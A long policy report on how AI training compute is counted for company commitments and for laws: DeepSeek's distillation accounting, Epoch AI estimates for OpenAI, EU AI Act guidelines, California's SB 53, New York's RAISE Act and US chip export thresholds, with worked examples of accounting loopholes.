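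To measure the effect of R1's answers, DeepSeek trained two versions of DeepSeek-V2.5, one with those answers in its training data and one without. The version trained on them scored 83.2 per cent on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, against 74.6 per cent for the other, and 37.4 against 31.1 per cent on a programming test. Its answers to the mathematics problems were also nearly twice as long, so the gain on MATH-500 came with more inference compute.

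The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* identifies the teacher only as "an internal DeepSeek-R1 model", so it is unclear which R1 model was used. DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025, a month after DeepSeek-V3. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes how DeepSeek trained the published R1 from DeepSeek-V3's pretrained base, so the finished R1 was probably not the teacher. An earlier R1 could have been trained from the same base, which existed before DeepSeek-V3's post-training began, or from an older one.

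Casper and colleagues, who use DeepSeek-V3 as their main example of misleading accounting, treat the teacher simply as R1 and object that DeepSeek had not reported its cost. The company has since reported it in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek used 512 H800s for about 198 hours to train R1-Zero, a version that learned its reasoning through reinforcement learning alone, and the same number of GPUs for about 80 hours to train R1 itself. Preparing the fine-tuning data took another 5,000 GPU-hours. The total is about 147,000 GPU-hours, or $294,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* gives the same figure, which excludes the roughly $6 million for the base model.

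If the missing teacher took about as much compute as the published R1 and shared DeepSeek-V3's base, including it would raise DeepSeek-V3's total by 5 per cent. If it came from an older base, that base's pretraining would count too. Epoch AI lists DeepSeek-V2 at 10^24 FLOP, close to a third of DeepSeek-V3's pretraining. Neither estimate includes the subject experts, the compute for running the teachers, or the trials with a 30-billion-parameter model that preceded R1. Casper and colleagues conclude that DeepSeek-V3 cost much more than $6 million. They are probably right, though on these figures the uncounted experiments matter more than the teacher they emphasise.

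The gap can be much wider for distilled models. A joint article by Epoch AI and policy writers from Google DeepMind divides the compute behind a distilled model into the student's training, the teacher's training and the teacher's generation of outputs for the student to learn from. Policies typically count only the student's training. DistilBERT, an early language model, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's performance with 3 per cent of the training compute. In 2025 Meta distilled its small and medium Llama 4 models from a larger one, Behemoth, for which Epoch AI's preliminary estimate was 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP. A commitment that covered only the smaller models would have left out most of the compute behind them.

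### A smaller run at a growing company

GPT-5 was probably the first main version of GPT to use less training compute than the model before it, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Training compute here covers only the final run, including post-training.

Epoch AI attributes the fall to new post-training methods, mostly based on reinforcement learning, that became available around September 2024 and train a model to reason through a problem before it answers. Before then, developers spent about a hundred times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training. With the new methods, tripling post-training compute helped at least as much as tripling pretraining compute, and cost far less because post-training was still so small. Epoch AI estimates that a developer could reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining. In its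 illustration, a model that needed $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training under the old methods would need $20 million and $2 million under the new ones, making the final run 89 per cent cheaper for the same performance. The tenfold saving in pretraining is a rough figure from limited data, and it varies with the test used.

OpenAI's earlier models give some idea of how strong the effect was. Between GPT-4o and o1, the company's first reasoning model, scores rose from 48 to 77 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, and from 50 to 95 per cent on a set of hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI and its co-authors think the additional training took less than 10 per cent of GPT-4o's pretraining compute. However, they are not certain that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o, and o1 also used more compute for each answer.

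OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time. Reinforcement learning on a large model is slow because the model has to attempt each task before it can learn from the result, and the methods still needed a lot of testing and good training problems. Rival companies were meanwhile releasing better programming models. A smaller model is also cheaper to run for customers, though Epoch AI doubts that this mattered much. It expected the fall in training compute to be temporary, since post-training compute was growing about tenfold every few months and would soon make up a large part of the total.

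If OpenAI had promised in early 2025 to train its next flagship model with less compute than GPT-4.5, it would have kept that promise with GPT-5. But its spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. That $4 billion increase is about 22 times the $180 million saved on the final training run in Epoch AI's illustration.

Final training runs already accounted for only about a tenth of OpenAI's spending on training and research compute in 2024. Epoch AI estimated the total at $5 billion, combining a reported $3 billion for training compute with $2 billion for research compute. The research figure is double the reported $1 billion because Epoch assumed that this was one year's share of a cost spread over two years. Epoch estimated that final runs cost about $500 million in total for the models OpenAI released or announced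 in the year to March 2025, including GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and the video model Sora Turbo. A promise to limit only final runs would not have restricted growth in the other $4.5 billion of spending.

The estimate for inference also depends on which company's spending is counted. OpenAI spent about $1.8 billion on inference in 2024, but this presumably excludes what Microsoft spent on running OpenAI's models in its own products. If OpenAI had transferred more of its customers to Microsoft, OpenAI's inference total would have fallen even if people used the models just as much.

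### How firm the estimates are

The growth in OpenAI's total compute use is the best supported of these figures because OpenAI disclosed its power capacity, which rose from about 0.6 gigawatts at the end of 2024 to 1.9 gigawatts a year later. Epoch AI converted the 1.9 gigawatts into 1.7 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. The bottom of that range is more than three times Epoch AI's central estimate for the year before.

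The spending figures are weaker. The 2024 figures come from documents OpenAI gave investors in September 2024, so they include a forecast for the last quarter, and the $9 billion for 2025 is also a projection. If OpenAI had spread its research costs over four years instead of two, the 2024 total would be $7 billion, and the increase in 2025 would be 29 per cent instead of 80.

The size of any single run is harder to establish. One of Epoch AI's tables puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, a figure apparently inferred from test scores. When Epoch AI tried that method on models whose compute it knew, the results were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and sometimes by as much as five. Epoch AI's cost estimate for GPT-4.5 assumes between 40,000 and 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days. At 40 per cent of peak speed, those chips would have performed between 1.2 × 10^26 and 5.7 × 10^26 FLOP, which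 is two to nine times the figure in the table. The ends of that range combine all the low guesses or all the high ones, so the true figure is probably well inside it. The gap between the two estimates is still larger than most promised reductions would be.

R1-Zero is a rare case where an outside estimate can be compared with the developer's own figures. Epoch AI and its co-authors estimated that its reinforcement learning used a fifth as much compute as the base model's pretraining. The chip-hours DeepSeek disclosed for it come to just under 4 per cent of those for pretraining, and the share of FLOP was probably lower still, because chips run less efficiently during reinforcement learning. Epoch AI thinks it very likely that GPT-4.5 used more compute than GPT-5, and it has good reasons. But if a company's commitment had depended on that comparison, outsiders would have needed the company's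 records to confirm it.

### Two sets of accounting rules

The 2024 *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large technology companies, is the AI industry's guidance on measuring training compute for laws and safety policies that apply above a compute threshold. It recommends counting every arithmetic operation equally, whatever the precision of the numbers, and accepts approximations that change the total by less than 5 per cent. If a developer makes several variants of one base model and more than one exceeds the threshold, the developer need report only the best of them about every six months.

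Casper and colleagues answered in 2025 with seven principles of their own:

1. Count all the money and compute that a developer spends on a project.
2. Leave out the cost of open resources that others made and the developer obtained free.
3. Leave out work that only reduces risks to society.
4. Accept reasonable estimates where exact figures are unavailable.
5. Require an itemised report that an auditor can check.
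6. Set separate thresholds for money and for compute.
7. Update the thresholds and standards regularly.

The sixth principle addresses the possibility that a developer close to one of the two thresholds, compute or money, could stay under it by switching the kind of data it uses. Text written by a model takes a lot of compute but little money, while text written by people is expensive but needs no compute.

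| | Frontier Model Forum | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher models | No explicit rule | Count, including their training |
| Discarded branches | Leave out | Count |
| Recomputation | Leave out | Count |
| Open resources | No explicit rule | Leave out, except the developer's own recent releases |
| Safety work | No explicit rule | Leave out if it only reduces risks to society |

The Forum excludes discarded branches because the final model contains nothing from them. That is true of the model's parameters, but researchers learn from a failed branch what to avoid in the next one. Casper and colleagues count failed branches as an integral part of development. Their wider rule is clearly better for a promised reduction, because so much of a developer's spending never reaches a final run. They acknowledge that it leaves a grey area, since basic research may help several later models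 and there is no obvious way to divide it among them.

The Forum has the stronger case on recomputation if compute is meant to stand in for capability. To save memory, a developer can discard intermediate results during training and recalculate them when needed. Recalculating all of them takes about eight operations per parameter and token instead of six, a third more, but the model learns the same thing, so there is no direct gain in capability. If the commitment is to use less compute, however, counting recomputation makes the declared figure easier to compare with the hardware. The chips do perform those operations, and an inspector who measures chips cannot tell repeated work from new work.

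The choice of methods that the Forum allows would cause more trouble than either exclusion. The Forum accepts both the formula and a simpler calculation, which multiplies chip-days by the chip's peak speed and doesn't adjust for time spent below that peak. For DeepSeek-V3's pretraining, the simpler method gives 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP at the 16-bit peak and 1.45 × 10^25 at the 8-bit peak, compared with 3.3 × 10^24 by the formula. An overestimate does little harm when first checking whether a model is near a threshold. But a developer that had promised a reduction could use the simpler method for its baseline and the formula afterwards, and report a cut of 65 to 77 per cent on identical training runs.

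Teacher models are the largest gap in the Forum's guidance. It treats a combination of models as a single model only if the developer has trained them together at some point. On a natural reading, a teacher that finished training before the student began would count separately, so its compute would not be included in the student's total. Casper and colleagues count the teacher and any queries a developer buys from another company's model, using an estimate if necessary. Even their rule can leave out most of the compute used to train an outside teacher. Denain and Wu mention Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude, Anthropic's model. Principle one would add the compute used to obtain those answers, which is tiny next to the compute used to train Claude.

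R1 is a good test of the rule on open resources because DeepSeek had published DeepSeek-V3 only weeks earlier. If every open model were exempt, R1 would count as 147,000 GPU-hours. The suggested exception for a developer's own releases of the previous six months would add the base model's 2.783 million hours, making the total 20 times as large. A company able to wait six months would still avoid counting the base model's hours, and so would a competitor that downloaded DeepSeek-V3 the day it appeared.

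Counting compute model by model can also count the same hours twice, as DeepSeek's two models illustrate. DeepSeek-V3 learned from an R1 model, and the published R1 was built on DeepSeek-V3's base. Assume for simplicity that the teacher was a separate model, built on the same base and using as much compute as the published R1. Counted in full, DeepSeek-V3 then took about 2.94 million GPU-hours and R1 took 2.93 million. These figures add up to 5.87 million, yet DeepSeek would have used only about 3.08 million hours for both models and the teacher. Double counting matters little when the question is whether each model deserves scrutiny, but a promise to cut the total would be meaningless if hours were counted twice. Counting everything the developer used in a year avoids the problem, since each hour appears once and nobody has to decide which model it served. Epoch AI and its co-authors suggest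 regulating organisations for a similar reason, because it avoids arguments about how to classify compute.

### Safety work as an exemption

Under Casper and colleagues' third principle, the developer's only purpose in doing the work must be to reduce risks to society, and the work must not make the model more capable as a side effect. Besides refusal training, their examples include removing images of child abuse from training data and testing a model for national security risks. They concede that safety and capability can't be cleanly separated, and that "safetywashing", presenting capability work as safety work, is common.

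In part of its post-training, DeepSeek-V3 judged its own answers by a vote, following constitutional AI, a method in which written principles guide a model's feedback on its own behaviour. DeepSeek reports both "notable alignment effects" and much better performance in subjective evaluations. This work would fail the second condition because it improved the model's performance, even though a company could honestly describe it as aligning the model with human wishes.

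Reward models, which score a model's answers during reinforcement learning, are harder to classify. The same reward model can give a dangerous answer a low score and a correct answer a high one, and there is no natural way to divide the FLOP between the two uses. Developers can even use a test for dangerous abilities to decide what to train next. The exemption therefore covers little beyond data filtering and some refusal training if read strictly, but a large part of modern post-training if read loosely.

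An auditor would struggle to enforce the strict reading. To confirm that a technique leaves capability unchanged, somebody has to train the model with and without the technique and compare the results, and the comparison only covers the abilities they test. The developer also writes the first draft of the justification and knows far more about the work than the auditor.

The effect of labelling post-training as safety work depends on how much compute post-training uses. For DeepSeek-V3, labelling the whole stage this way would have lowered the company's compute count by less than 0.2 per cent. Epoch AI and its co-authors thought in 2025 that reasoning training could soon make up most of the training compute in leading models. A company could then leave half of a training run out of its count by labelling it as safety work.

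The case for exempting safety work is also weaker for a promised reduction than for a threshold law. Under a threshold law, safety work might push a model over the threshold and bring new duties, which would punish the developer for its caution. A reduction compares two years, so if safety work counts in both, a developer that keeps doing the same amount loses nothing. Only a developer that wants to do more would need an allowance. A commitment could set this at a fixed amount, say 5 per cent of the baseline, for safety work that the developer reports separately and an auditor accepts, possibly on condition that the developer publishes the results. Anything above the allowance would count like any other compute.

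## Laws that count training compute: the EU, California and New York

The EU, California and New York have passed laws with rules for counting training compute. They use the count to decide which models are advanced enough for extra duties, such as safety tests and incident reports. None of these laws caps compute. A developer may train a model with a hundred times the threshold if it carries out the duties, and a developer that halves its compute but stays above the threshold still has the same duties. But these laws are the most detailed official attempts to define a model's total training compute, so anyone drafting a commitment to reduce compute is likely to borrow from them.

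### The European threshold

The European Union's AI Act has rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. The strictest apply to models with "systemic risk", a class meant for models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced ones. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Its provider, normally the company that develops the model and puts it on the EU market under its own name, must then evaluate it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft.

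Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a provider may contest the presumption by arguing that its model is not among the most advanced. It must supply the evidence and cannot rely on safeguards it has added or plans to add. Its duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission can also put a model below 10^25 FLOP in the class if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

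The capability level the threshold represents also rises as the best models improve. Erben and colleagues recommended using such thresholds to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and 10^25 FLOP roughly did so at first. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) counted about 20 models above that threshold at the end of 2024, and no known model above 10^26 FLOP.

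Providers must estimate a model's total training compute before the main pretraining run begins. If the estimate is above the threshold, they must notify the Commission within two weeks, and if it is below, they must keep tracking the total for as long as the model exists. These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). It can fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

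The European Commission's AI Office has mostly relied on technical talks with companies to enforce the AI Act and expects to use its formal powers when those talks are not enough, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*. The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by the lawyer Andreas Mätzler.

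### What the Commission counts

The Act describes training compute as "cumulative" but doesn't list what counts toward the total. Recital 111, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, refers to activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment" and gives pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as examples. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 give more detail. They are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. The Commission's page for the guidelines lists no later version.

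As a general rule, providers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. The guidelines then settle the main cases.

| Activity | Counted? |
|---|---|
| Computation that directly updates the model's parameters | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including rejected samples | Yes |
| Training earlier models whose parameters go into the new one | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
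| Training a teacher model used in distillation | No |
| Training reward models and other auxiliary models | No |
| Evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke harmful behaviour) | No |
| Exploratory research and failed experiments with synthetic data | No |
| Recalculating intermediate results to save memory | No |

The Commission agrees with the Frontier Model Forum, rather than with the seven accounting principles of Casper and colleagues, on how to treat discarded research and recomputation. A company that had promised to reduce its total could easily use several of these distinctions to move compute out of the count.

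The compute used to train an older model counts toward the 10^25 FLOP threshold if a developer continues training that model, but not if the developer trains a new model on the old one's answers. Suppose the old model took 8 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Continuing its training with another 4 × 10^24 would bring the total to 1.2 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. If the developer instead used 1 × 10^24 to generate answers from the old model and 4 × 10^24 to train a new student model on them, the total would be 5 × 10^24, half the threshold, even though this would take more additional compute than continued training and the student would still learn from the old model.

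A developer can also lower its compute total by publishing its synthetic data. The Commission leaves out the compute used to generate public synthetic data because such data may be indistinguishable from other public data. That is a good reason to excuse a company that finds the data online, but the exclusion also covers the company that generated the data and knows how much compute that took. A model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP of training and 3 × 10^24 FLOP of private data generation is above the threshold, but it drops below if its developer puts the data on a public website.

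The line between rejected samples and failed experiments depends on how the developer describes its work. In the guidelines' example, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 would count the compute for all 100. If an experiment fails and the developer discards all its results, the compute doesn't count. A developer could divide its work into small experiments, keep the successful ones and call the rest failures.

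The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A company might therefore train a very large teacher model, never sell it, and release only a student model whose compute total omits the teacher's training. However, the Commission treats a model as being on the market if the company uses it in internal processes that are essential for providing a product to others. A teacher could well meet that test, but the guidelines don't mention teachers in that passage, so it is unclear whether the test covers them.

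The EU lets a provider estimate training compute by any method it judges accurate to within 30 per cent of the figure it reports, if it documents its assumptions. A provider that reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore have a true total of 1.17 × 10^25, above the threshold. The margin could distort a promised cut even more. If the true total were 10 units in both years, a developer could report 14.3 units in the first year and 7.7 in the second, an apparent cut of 46 per cent, while staying within the margin. A reduction agreement that used the EU method would at least have to require the same method and assumptions in both years.

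### When a model is a new model

A law that sets a cumulative total has to specify when the count restarts from zero. The Commission changed its position on this. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Office Clarifies Key Obligations for AI Models*, the Commission's April 2025 draft would have treated a fine-tuned model as new if the fine-tuning used more than about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, even if a company was fine-tuning its own model. The company would have had to document the new model separately.

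Under the final guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with its large pretraining run. Any later changes made by the provider or on its behalf are part of the same model, whether they come before or after release. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two versions, notes that the compute threshold at which a modified model counts as new now applies only to modifications by other companies.

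This protects the total against two of the tricks described earlier. The hypothetical developer that split its post-training among five variants could no longer report 2 units for each. On a natural reading of the guidelines, the variants count as one model, with a total of 4 units of pretraining and post-training. Hiring a contractor to do the post-training would not lower that total either.

The same definition would work badly in a promise not to train new models. A developer could pretrain one base model, then use ten times as much compute on reinforcement learning over the following years without making a new model under this definition. Erben and colleagues had warned that frequent updates make it harder and harder to tell new models from modified ones. The Commission avoids this difficulty for companies' own models by treating all of them as modified ones. A pause would have to specify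 which training activity stops, because a ban on new models would still allow most post-training.

The definition also affects the Act's deadlines. A company that put a model on the market before 2 August 2025 has until 2 August 2027 to comply, and this extra time covers the model's whole life. Because later improvements count as part of the same model, a company that keeps building on an old base appears to keep the later deadline for the improved versions, while a competitor that starts a new pretraining run does not get it.

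### One large fine-tune or several small ones

Different rules apply when another company, known as a downstream modifier, modifies the model. The Commission considers the modifier to be a provider only if its work significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. It treats the use of more than a third of the original model's training compute as an indication of such a change. If the modifier does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. For a model with systemic risk, that is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24. For other general-purpose models, it is a third of 10^23 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^22, because the Commission normally considers a model to be general-purpose above 10^23.

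Take an original model that used 3 × 10^25 FLOP. One third of that is 10^25.

| Modification by another company | Compute | Share of original | Above the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fine-tune | 1.2 × 10^25 | 40% | Yes |
| Three fine-tunes in succession | 4 × 10^24 each | 13% each | Not one by one; yes if added up |
| One fine-tune, original compute unknown | 4 × 10^24 | Unknown | Yes, because the limit is 3.3 × 10^24 |

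The three successive fine-tunes together use as much compute as the single large one, and the guidelines do not specify whether to add them up. They refer throughout to "the modification", in the singular, which favours treating each fine-tune separately. But the one-third figure is only indicative, and the underlying test is whether the model has changed significantly. The Commission could therefore consider the three together, but it has not committed to doing so.

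The gap widens if each fine-tune comes from a different company and each measures its work against the model it received. The first company could add just under a third of the original compute, and the second just under a third of the new total. After three rounds, the modifications would total 1.37 times the original training compute without any company crossing the limit. A clause requiring every modifier to measure against the original pretrained model and count all earlier modifications would prevent this, but each company would have to pass its compute figures to the next.

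The last row of the table means that a company using 4 × 10^24 FLOP to fine-tune a model has no new duties if the original developer publishes the model's training compute, but becomes a provider if the developer keeps it secret and nobody can estimate it. For every model above the 10^25 FLOP threshold, the rule is stricter for the modifier when the original training compute is unknown.

A related gap affects models just below the threshold. If a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and an unrelated company trains it further with 2 × 10^24, the total is 1.1 × 10^25. The second company normally does not become a provider, because it added only 22 per cent of the original compute, and the first company did not do the additional training. Neither company would clearly have to notify the Commission, which would have to use its power to designate the model instead.

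The duties that come with crossing the one-third limit depend on the original model. If it was an ordinary general-purpose model, the modifier only has to document the modification and the data used for it. If it had systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too, and the modifier takes on the heavier duties. The European Commission's *General FAQ* calls such cases exceptional, and the guidelines say that few modifications currently reach the limit. The guidelines' reason for using a relative limit is that the same fine-tune takes more compute on a larger model. A fixed figure would catch ordinary adaptations of the largest models and miss major changes to small ones.

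Many customers fine-tune a model through the developer's online service and never receive its parameters, which can make it unclear who the modifier is. The Commission would decide these cases individually, and who controls the parameters may be an important factor. If the developer controls them, the fine-tuning may count as the developer's own, with its compute added to the model's running total.

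### Classing a model by how it behaves

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, published an external study by Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) that takes a different approach. *A framework to categorise modified general-purpose AI models as new models* proposes looking at how much a modification has changed the model's behaviour. An evaluator can compare the two models' results across a range of abilities, or compare their answers question by question. When direct measurement is impractical, the evaluator can use proxies such as the compute and data used for the modification.

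The two kinds of direct comparison can disagree. Suppose the original and the modified model each answer 70 out of 100 test questions correctly. Their average scores are identical, but as many as 60 of the 100 results could have changed, 30 from right to wrong and 30 from wrong to right. Only comparing the answers one by one would reveal those changes.

A behavioural test would deal better with the three small fine-tunes, provided the evaluator always compared the latest version with the original. It would also cover modifications that have a large effect but use little compute. Fine-tuning a model to stop refusing dangerous requests, for example, might use far less than a hundredth of the original compute. The test would also exempt a company that had used a lot of compute to little effect.

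However, somebody has to choose the questions and decide how much change is too much, and a developer that knows the questions can train the model to answer them as before. A company also can't apply the test until the modified model exists, whereas it can plan its compute in advance. The study presents the method as one part of a broader assessment, which seems right. The method could help decide whether a model is new, but it can't replace a count of FLOP in a promise to use less compute.

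The Commission adopted the simpler stand-in. The paper *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) finds that the Act still has no clear definition of a model, and attributes to this much of the uncertainty about modified models, including whether some of them are regulated at all.

### California's two bills

California first tried to regulate by compute in 2024, with SB 1047. The version the legislature passed would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. Under a separate threshold for fine-tuning, which Pistillo and Villalobos describe, a company that fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, would have created a new covered model. Copies with less fine-tuning, unmodified copies, and copies combined with other software would have counted as "derivatives" of the original.

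California's fixed limit is 30 per cent of the compute of a base model trained with exactly 10^26 FLOP, close to the European third. For a base ten times as large, it is only 3 per cent. An outside company that added 4 × 10^25 FLOP to a model of 3 × 10^26 would stay well under the European limit, at 13 per cent, but exceed the Californian one. A fixed limit is better suited to regulating how much new training takes place, while a relative limit is better suited to regulating how much the model changes.

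An earlier version of the bill, from May 2024, tried to account for better algorithms. It covered models that could reasonably be expected to perform as well on common benchmarks as a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. This amounted to a threshold on effective compute, since a developer could not have avoided the law by reaching the same ability with fewer operations. The legislature replaced it with a simple count of operations. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, questioning whether a threshold should be based on cost and number of computations or on a system's actual risks.

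A year later he signed SB 53, which also has a threshold of 10^26 operations. According to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the count covers the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. SB 53 drops the separate threshold for fine-tuning. If a model started at 8 × 10^25 operations and received three fine-tunes of 10^25 each, the third would take it over the threshold, to 1.1 × 10^26. California's rule is therefore clearer than the European one on successive modifications.

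California's law is less clear about compute used outside the training run. Orrick's list doesn't include generating synthetic data or training teacher models, while the EU's recital explicitly includes synthetic data. A developer that used 9 × 10^25 FLOP for training and 3 × 10^25 to generate private synthetic data would exceed 10^26 under the EU's counting method, but could argue that it had stayed below that threshold under California's.

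SB 53 is a transparency law. It focuses on catastrophic risk, such as a model contributing to the death or serious injury of at least 50 people or to $1 billion in damage, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. The California Legislature's *SB 53* requires a "large frontier developer" to write, follow and publish a safety framework. A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, according to PolicyRisk's *California SB 53*. Illinois's SB 315 also uses developer revenue as a criterion.

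A revenue test is a sensible way to spare small companies, and including affiliates' revenue stops a large company from avoiding the test by moving its training into a subsidiary with no sales. But revenue is a poor measure of compute. A company funded by investors could train a very large model with almost no revenue, and a price war can reduce a developer's revenue while its training grows. A reduction agreement could use revenue to decide who takes part, but it would need another measure to decide whether anyone had cut back.

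### New York and distillation

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, as SB 1047 had. It also explicitly covered any model distilled from one of these if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute.

At $2 an hour per H100 and 40 per cent of peak speed, $5 million buys about 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP. That is less than 4 per cent of 10^26, so the clause would have covered student models far below the main threshold, but only if the teacher was itself a covered model. DeepSeek-V3, which cost $5.576 million to train, would have met the cost test but still fallen outside the law, because its known relatives all used far less than 10^26 FLOP.

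Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on condition of amendments that brought it much closer to California's law, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The June 2025 text is therefore not a reliable guide to developers' duties under the amended act. It is still a useful example of drafting because it covers student models without specifying how much of the teacher model's compute to count toward the student's total. That decision would be harder to avoid under a cap on total compute, unless the cap counted all the compute a developer used in a year.

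### Two names for one model

In June 2026 Anthropic introduced Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which it described as one model with different safeguards. Should a law or a promise count them as one model or two?

Compute from a pretraining run shared by two variants should be counted once. The European guidelines support this, because both variants come from the same run and the same company. The definitions in SB 1047 would probably have led to the same result, since they treated a copy with little or no fine-tuning as only a derivative. In a hypothetical case where the shared training took 10 units of compute and the safeguards for each variant took another 0.1, the company used 10.2 units. Counting the variants as two complete models would give 20.2. A company that did this in its baseline year could later switch to counting the shared training once and report a cut of about half without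 using any less compute.

A company could manipulate an average per model just as easily. The 10.2 units average 5.1 per product name, and adding a third variant with the same safeguards budget would lower that to about 3.4, even though the company would have used slightly more compute.

Assessing risk requires a different rule because two variants trained with nearly the same number of FLOP may differ greatly in what users can get them to do. A commitment about dangerous capabilities would have to require testing each variant separately, or testing the one with the fewest safeguards and applying the result to all. The second option is cheaper and harder to evade. It also covers the possibility that someone removes the safeguards from the more restricted variant or steals the shared parameters.

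A limit on the number of new models would go wrong however variants are counted. If all variants of a base model count as one model, a developer can release as many as it likes. If each counts separately, the developer has a reason to combine them under one name and switch safeguards on or off for different customers.

### Adjusting the count for cheaper methods

Pistillo and Villalobos look at the same problem from the developer's side. They examine four ways to get a more capable model without crossing a training-compute threshold, and propose a correction for each. Much of their argument concerns Executive Order 14110, the 2023 US order that required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the techniques matter for any law that counts compute.

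| Technique | How it avoids the threshold | Proposed correction |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | The developer trains below the threshold, then adds a large fine-tune | Count fine-tuning above 15% of the original compute |
| Reuse of an earlier model | A new model learns from an old one that is itself below the threshold | Assume a compute saving of up to about 10 times |
| Model expansion | The developer enlarges a trained model instead of starting again | Assume a compute saving of 20 to 76% |
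| Extra inference | A model with less training does more work on each answer | Include inference compute |

The 15 per cent figure rests on a finding that fine-tuning raised a language model's performance by a statistically significant amount, about 2 per cent, once the compute used for fine-tuning reached 14.4 per cent of the original training compute. This is weak evidence for a legal threshold, because in three families of models that the researchers compare, fine-tuning took less than 10 per cent of training compute and could still raise scores markedly, especially on narrow tasks. A cut-off also means that a developer could train a model with 8.8 × 10^25 FLOP, fine-tune it with another 14 per cent and end just above 10^26 FLOP, with none of the fine-tuning counted. California and the EU now count all fine-tuning compute, which is simpler and better.

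The corrections for reuse and expansion cover practices that the enacted rules mostly do not address. Reuse includes distillation and two related reinforcement learning methods, kickstarting and reincarnation, in which developers use an already trained model (the teacher) to help train a new one (the student). Under the proposed correction, a regulator could treat a student trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP as if it had used up to 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which would put it over the European threshold. The Commission's later guidelines instead exclude the teacher's training compute.

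For expansion, the result depends heavily on the exact factor. A developer might enlarge an old model and use 4 × 10^24 FLOP in total. If the method saved 20 per cent, training the same model from scratch would have taken 5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is half the threshold. If it saved 76 per cent, the figure would be about 1.7 × 10^25, well above the threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that their estimates come from experiments not designed to measure such savings, and they call for more research.

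The largest gap in these laws is that they don't count inference compute, which a developer can use in place of training compute. By one estimate, using 100 to 1,000 times more inference compute than the usual optimum can generally save about 99 per cent of the training compute. In mathematics and programming, using 100,000 to a million times more can cut training compute by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. Inference would be awkward to count because a customer may choose how long the model works on a problem, months after the developer has reported its training total. A regulator would have to count the most inference compute that the developer allows for each answer.

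These corrections suit laws that use compute to find capable models, but they would cause confusion in a promise to use less compute. An inspector could not check an adjusted total against the hardware, because it includes operations that no chip performed. Changing the assumed saving from 20 to 76 per cent would also more than triple the figure for an identical run. Such a promise would need the plain number of operations, including those used for teacher models and inference. If the aim is to hold back capability, the adjusted figure is more informative, but the parties would have to agree on one set of factors for both years before either year's total is known.

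## US export controls: chips designed to fall below the line

The US government has restricted exports of AI hardware since October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Department of Commerce, requires exporters to obtain a licence before they sell advanced AI chips to China and some other countries. The controls are meant to restrict other countries' computing power, so they are not a promise by the United States to cut its own. But they show how a manufacturer responds when a government sets a numerical limit for a product and billions of dollars of sales depend on whether its chips fall below that limit.

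### How the bureau measures a chip

The main measure is total processing performance, or TPP. It multiplies a chip's peak speed by the length of the numbers it works on:

$$\text{TPP} = R \times b$$

R is the rated speed in trillions of operations per second, counting a multiplication and the addition that follows it as two operations. The bit length, b, is the number of binary digits in each number multiplied. Shorter numbers are less precise but quicker to process. Many chips double their speed when the bit length halves, so their TPP stays the same. If a chip's TPP differs between number formats, the highest value counts. The rated speed must exclude any gain from skipping zeros, a shortcut some chips use.

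For the fastest versions of three Nvidia chips, the calculation at 16 bits is:

- A100: 312 × 16 = 4,992
- H100: 989.5 × 16 = 15,832
- H20: 148 × 16 = 2,368

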